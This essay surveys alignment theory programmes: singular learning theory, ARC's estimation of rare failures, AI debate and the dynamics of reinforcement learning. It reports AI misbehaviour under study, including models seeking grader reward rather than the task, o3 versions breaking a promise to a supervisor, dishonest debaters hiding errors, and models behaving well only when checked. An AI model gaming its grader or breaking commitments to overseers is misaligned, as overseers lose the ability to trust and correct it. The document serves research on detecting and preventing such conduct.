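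In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares AI safety to the safety of early steam engines. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. It also wanted research into how engines behave at higher pressures, because high-pressure engines were too valuable to give up. Hoogland compares the valves to the guardrails on today's AI models and the pressure tests to evaluations before release, and thinks AI likewise needs a theory that can predict when a system will fail.

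The boiler story supports engineering at least as well as theory. All the immediate remedies were practical, and thermodynamics arrived decades later. It explained how much work heat can do, but not when a riveted iron plate will fail. Inspection and construction standards did much to make boilers safer. But engineers could learn from exploding boilers because each accident was visible and local. Hoogland's argument is strongest for failures that people can't see or can't recover from.

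### How safety differs from performance

For most of the productive explanations in machine learning, researchers had a trusted score to improve, such as test error or training time, but in safety they often have none. This makes theory less productive, because it is hard to tell a good derivation from a bad one. It also weakens the case for engineering, which depends on scores even more. If a model behaves well because it has learned what the test rewards, tinkering may improve its score without making it safer.

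Rare and hidden failures make theory more necessary. It takes about three million random tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million requests. At a rate of one in a million, a system that answers a billion requests a day would still fail about a thousand times a day. The tests also provide little evidence about failures that occur only in circumstances the testers did not include. Certificates were useful because they covered attacks nobody had tried.

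Theory that comes before the systems it describes is probably less productive than theory that explains existing ones. The explanations compared so far all started from something people could run, so they are poor evidence about theory that comes first. AdaBoost is a better precedent, since Kearns and Valiant asked their question before any practical boosting algorithm existed. But their question was stated precisely from the start, and researchers in much of alignment theory are still trying to state their questions that precisely.

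Four current programmes illustrate these differences, ranging from a general theory of learning to an explanation of one fault that researchers have already measured.

### Singular learning theory

Two networks can do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, describes which of several solutions an idealized learner will give the most weight. This learner weights every possible setting of its parameters by how well that setting fits the data.

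The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. With one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the settings whose loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum extend 0.01 to either side, and $\lambda$ is ½. With a loss of $w^4$, they extend 0.1 to either side, and $\lambda$ is ¼. A low coefficient therefore means a broad basin, which counts as a simple solution in the theory.

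Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this to alignment. With $n$ training examples, the idealized learner prefers the region with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss at the best point in the region. Suppose a simple but misaligned solution has a loss of 0.02 and a coefficient of 10, while the intended solution has a loss of 0.01 and a coefficient of 50. With 10,000 examples the totals are 292 and 561, so the learner strongly prefers the misaligned solution. With 100,000 examples they are 2,115 and 1,576, and the preference reverses. The changeover comes at about 43,000 examples. Data that correctly specifies the intended behaviour can therefore still produce something else, if there is too little of it.

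This account of how alignment could fail is clear, but it describes the idealized learner, and real training uses stochastic gradient descent. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and proposes testing the predictions experimentally. The theory has produced a way to estimate $\lambda$ for a trained network by sampling weights near the solution. In small language models, the estimate rises and levels off in stages that match changes in what the model has learned. In a simple game on a grid, agents jumped from crude strategies to better and more complex ones, and $\lambda$ rose as their mistakes became less serious.

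These results describe training without changing it. In 2026 George Wang and Daniel Murfet reported a method called patterning, which runs the calculation backwards to find which training examples to emphasize. They used it on a network that judges whether brackets are balanced. Such a network can fit its training data by checking that the brackets nest properly, or just by checking that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, which gives the wrong answer for ")(". By adjusting the data, they could choose which of these algorithms the network learned.

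The theory has led to a method that changes what a network learns, but only on tasks where researchers already know the competing solutions. To use it for alignment, they would first have to identify the misaligned solution in a large model. Sharpness-aware minimization gives another reason for caution. It is designed to find flat solutions, but these did not reliably generalize better, and the local learning coefficient is also a measure of flatness, though a more careful one.

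### Estimating rare behaviours

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, works on failures too rare to find by testing. It wants to calculate a model's probability of misbehaving from its internal structure, without waiting to see an example.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 10,000. In 65,536 random tests, each condition will appear about six or seven times, but the two will almost certainly never appear together. If the conditions are unrelated, multiplying their probabilities gives an estimated failure rate of one input in 100 million. This estimate is too low if the conditions tend to occur together. ARC presumes that quantities are independent until someone finds a reason in the model's structure to think otherwise, and then revises the estimate.

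In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested estimates of this kind on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare behaviour was a harmless one, choosing a particular token that the model seldom chose. They ran each model more than four billion times to find the true probabilities, and used tokens with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method 65,536 runs.

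Importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the rare token more likely, then correct for the bias this introduces. Extrapolation methods, which are closer to ARC's theory, fit a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to the rare case. Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Extrapolation, the method closer to the theory, therefore lost to importance sampling, a better-established technique, as arc-gv and AMSGrad did to theirs. ARC still has a reason to pursue extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behaviour or come close to causing it. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password, nothing guides the search towards that password. But the experiment contained no such triggers, so it does not show that extrapolation would do better with them.

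Researchers can score this work, which is an advantage over most alignment theory. On small models, they can check whether an estimated probability is close to the true one by running the model billions of times. ARC later adopted a general standard based on this, which is that an estimate from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Random sampling is a well-defined baseline, and researchers can't make it artificially weak by undertuning it.

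### Debate

Debate addresses the missing score directly. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that when a question is too hard for people to judge, two AI systems should argue opposite sides and a person should pick the winner. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

Their theoretical support came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single written proof can check answers to problems in the class NP. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, the judge can check answers to problems in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a much larger class. For example, proving that White can force a win in a board game may require covering every possible reply, which is too much to read. In a debate, one side names White's best move, the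 other names Black's best reply, and so on. The judge only has to look at the final position.

In the first experiment in "AI safety via debate", the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two competing debaters, who could see the whole digit, chose them. This showed that competition can make a poorly informed judge more accurate, but it did not show that debate works for hard arguments.

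Then, in 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that in tests with people, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Suppose the debater claims that a very large number is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent can use a standard test to show that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal any factor, so the opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't say where. The opponent could show the judge this test, but many real questions have no comparable test. The original theorem did not cover the problem because it assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power.

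Theorists have since tried to repair this. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with far more. In 2025 they dealt with hidden errors by asking the opponent to give each step a probability instead of finding the false step. In the example, the opponent can honestly give a 1 per cent chance of a factor in each range, and these chances add up to enough doubt to defeat the claim.

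The same doubts would defeat a true claim argued this way. The guarantee therefore requires stability, which roughly means that the question has some argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities. Nobody can prove that the questions people care about have such an argument, so finding out takes experiments on real questions.

The best-known experiments with language models used simpler debates. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue over questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48 to 76 per cent, and of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. The mixed results are discouraging because a person overseeing a much more capable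 system may have all the information and still not understand it. Both experiments also used questions with known answers, so researchers could score the judges, but they will not be able to do so where debate is most needed.

### The dynamics of reinforcement learning

The newest programme started from a fault researchers had already seen in language models trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a grader, usually another program, scores the model's answers, and some models began to reason about what the grader would reward. This reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model pursuing a high score behaves the same as one pursuing the task itself whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

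In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader by changing what the model believes. They trained two copies of the model, each on different invented documents, such as news articles. One copy learned that its grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then leans more than the other toward what it learned the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

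They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
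| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely to side with the grader during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, also describes a check on the method, in which the researchers trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

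The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This was a small project on one model, which probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3.

To explain why such a trait spreads, researchers have borrowed from population genetics. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if an answer $y$ shows the trait and 0 if not, and let $w(y)$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the share of answers with the trait is then exactly

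$$\Delta\,\mathbb E[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s),$$

which is a form of the Price equation. The covariance is positive if training makes answers with the trait more likely on average. It doesn't matter whether the trait caused the higher reward or merely accompanied it.

GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a small step of size $\eta$, $w$ is about 1 plus $\eta$ times the advantage. If a share $q$ of answers have a trait, and those answers have a mean advantage of $\bar A$, the trait's share grows by about $\eta q\bar A$.

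Suppose half of all answers are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. One answer in ten mentions the grader, and 80 per cent of those are correct, so answers that mention the grader have a mean advantage of 0.6. With $\eta=0.1$, their share rises from 10 to about 10.6 per cent in one step, even if mentioning the grader did nothing to make them correct.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on an artificial policy with a short list of possible actions. Traits correlated with good actions spread although nothing rewarded them directly, and the equation tracked their spread closely. It could hardly have failed in that setting, because it is an identity. A more demanding test would be to use it to predict, before training a real language model, what the model will do.

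The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence that theories that explain working methods after the fact can also generate new ones. If the trait is the reward, the same calculation implies that the average reward should rise at a rate proportional to its standard deviation within a group. With right-or-wrong answers, the deviation is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, so progress slows about fivefold. The deviation is zero on problems that the model never solves. Beam's developers fitted one constant on a single training run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, so the formula accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation. The developers also found that changes to the reward suppressed misbehaviour as predicted.

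This is close to a usable technique, and it resembles the successful cases. The formula includes how common a trait is at the start and how much the reward favours it. A developer who expects a bad trait to spread can therefore change the starting model or the reward before an expensive run.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors develop a more general framework, called trait selection decomposition, and test it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work on every kind of task. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same conclusion. If 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced about ten times, while guessing what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 1,000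 steps. Adding variety, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, could therefore reinforce this guessing.

The equations also show that training does nothing to remove reward-seeking if a reward-seeking model and an honest one give the same answers whenever a grader is present. Both models then get the same rewards, so the mean advantage of reward-seeking is zero. For training to remove it, someone has to find situations in which the two behave differently, which was the purpose of Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

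Alignment theory contributed at the beginning. Writers such as Evan Hubinger in 2019 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023 had described models that pursue their training signal for its own sake, or behave well only while someone is checking. Experimenters learned from this work what to look for, which supports Rogers's point about failures that theorists anticipate, but the work did not produce a training method. The equations that may help developers prevent the problem came only after people had measured it.

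### When AI writes the proofs

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians failed to prove for decades, and write the proofs in a form that a computer can check. If alignment theory has been slow because proofs are hard, people should now expect it to progress faster.

Past cases suggest that making proofs easier to produce would help most when the goal is the guarantee itself. Randomized smoothing is one such case, and an AI system might have found the best possible bound at once. Other methods would have gained less. A proof checker would have rejected the 2014 convergence proof for Adam, but correcting that proof hardly changed how anyone trained networks. With Muon and direct preference optimization, the hard part was knowing what to derive.

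Debate shows a limit of automated proof. Even if an AI system had instantly proved in 2018 that debate reaches PSPACE, the theorem would still have assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. People learned that this assumption was wrong by watching other people argue. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement describes what anyone wants. If an AI system also writes the statement, it may produce one that is easier to prove than the one people needed, so someone has to read the definitions carefully.

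Making proofs easier to produce can still help theorists choose which statements to prove. A theorist who proposes a definition of safe behaviour can ask an AI system to derive its consequences and drop the definition if they are absurd, for example if a model that refuses every request counts as perfectly safe. Work that took months might take an afternoon. But AI systems also make experiments easier to run and speed up research on capabilities, so theory will not necessarily advance faster than either.

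ARC has already turned part of its programme into a problem that an AI system could work on. In 2025 it posed a conjecture about reversible circuits, which permute the set of $3n$-bit strings. About $2^{2n}$ inputs end in $n$ zeros, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about $2^n$ such cases, or about a million when $n$ is 20, and is very unlikely to have none. The conjecture is that every circuit with no such cases has a short explanation that a fast program can check, while for almost all random circuits no explanation would pass the same check.

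A proof would support ARC's view that a network's surprising regularities have explanations in its structure. It would not necessarily provide a way to find those explanations, and it would not show that a trained language model resembles a random circuit closely enough for the result to apply.
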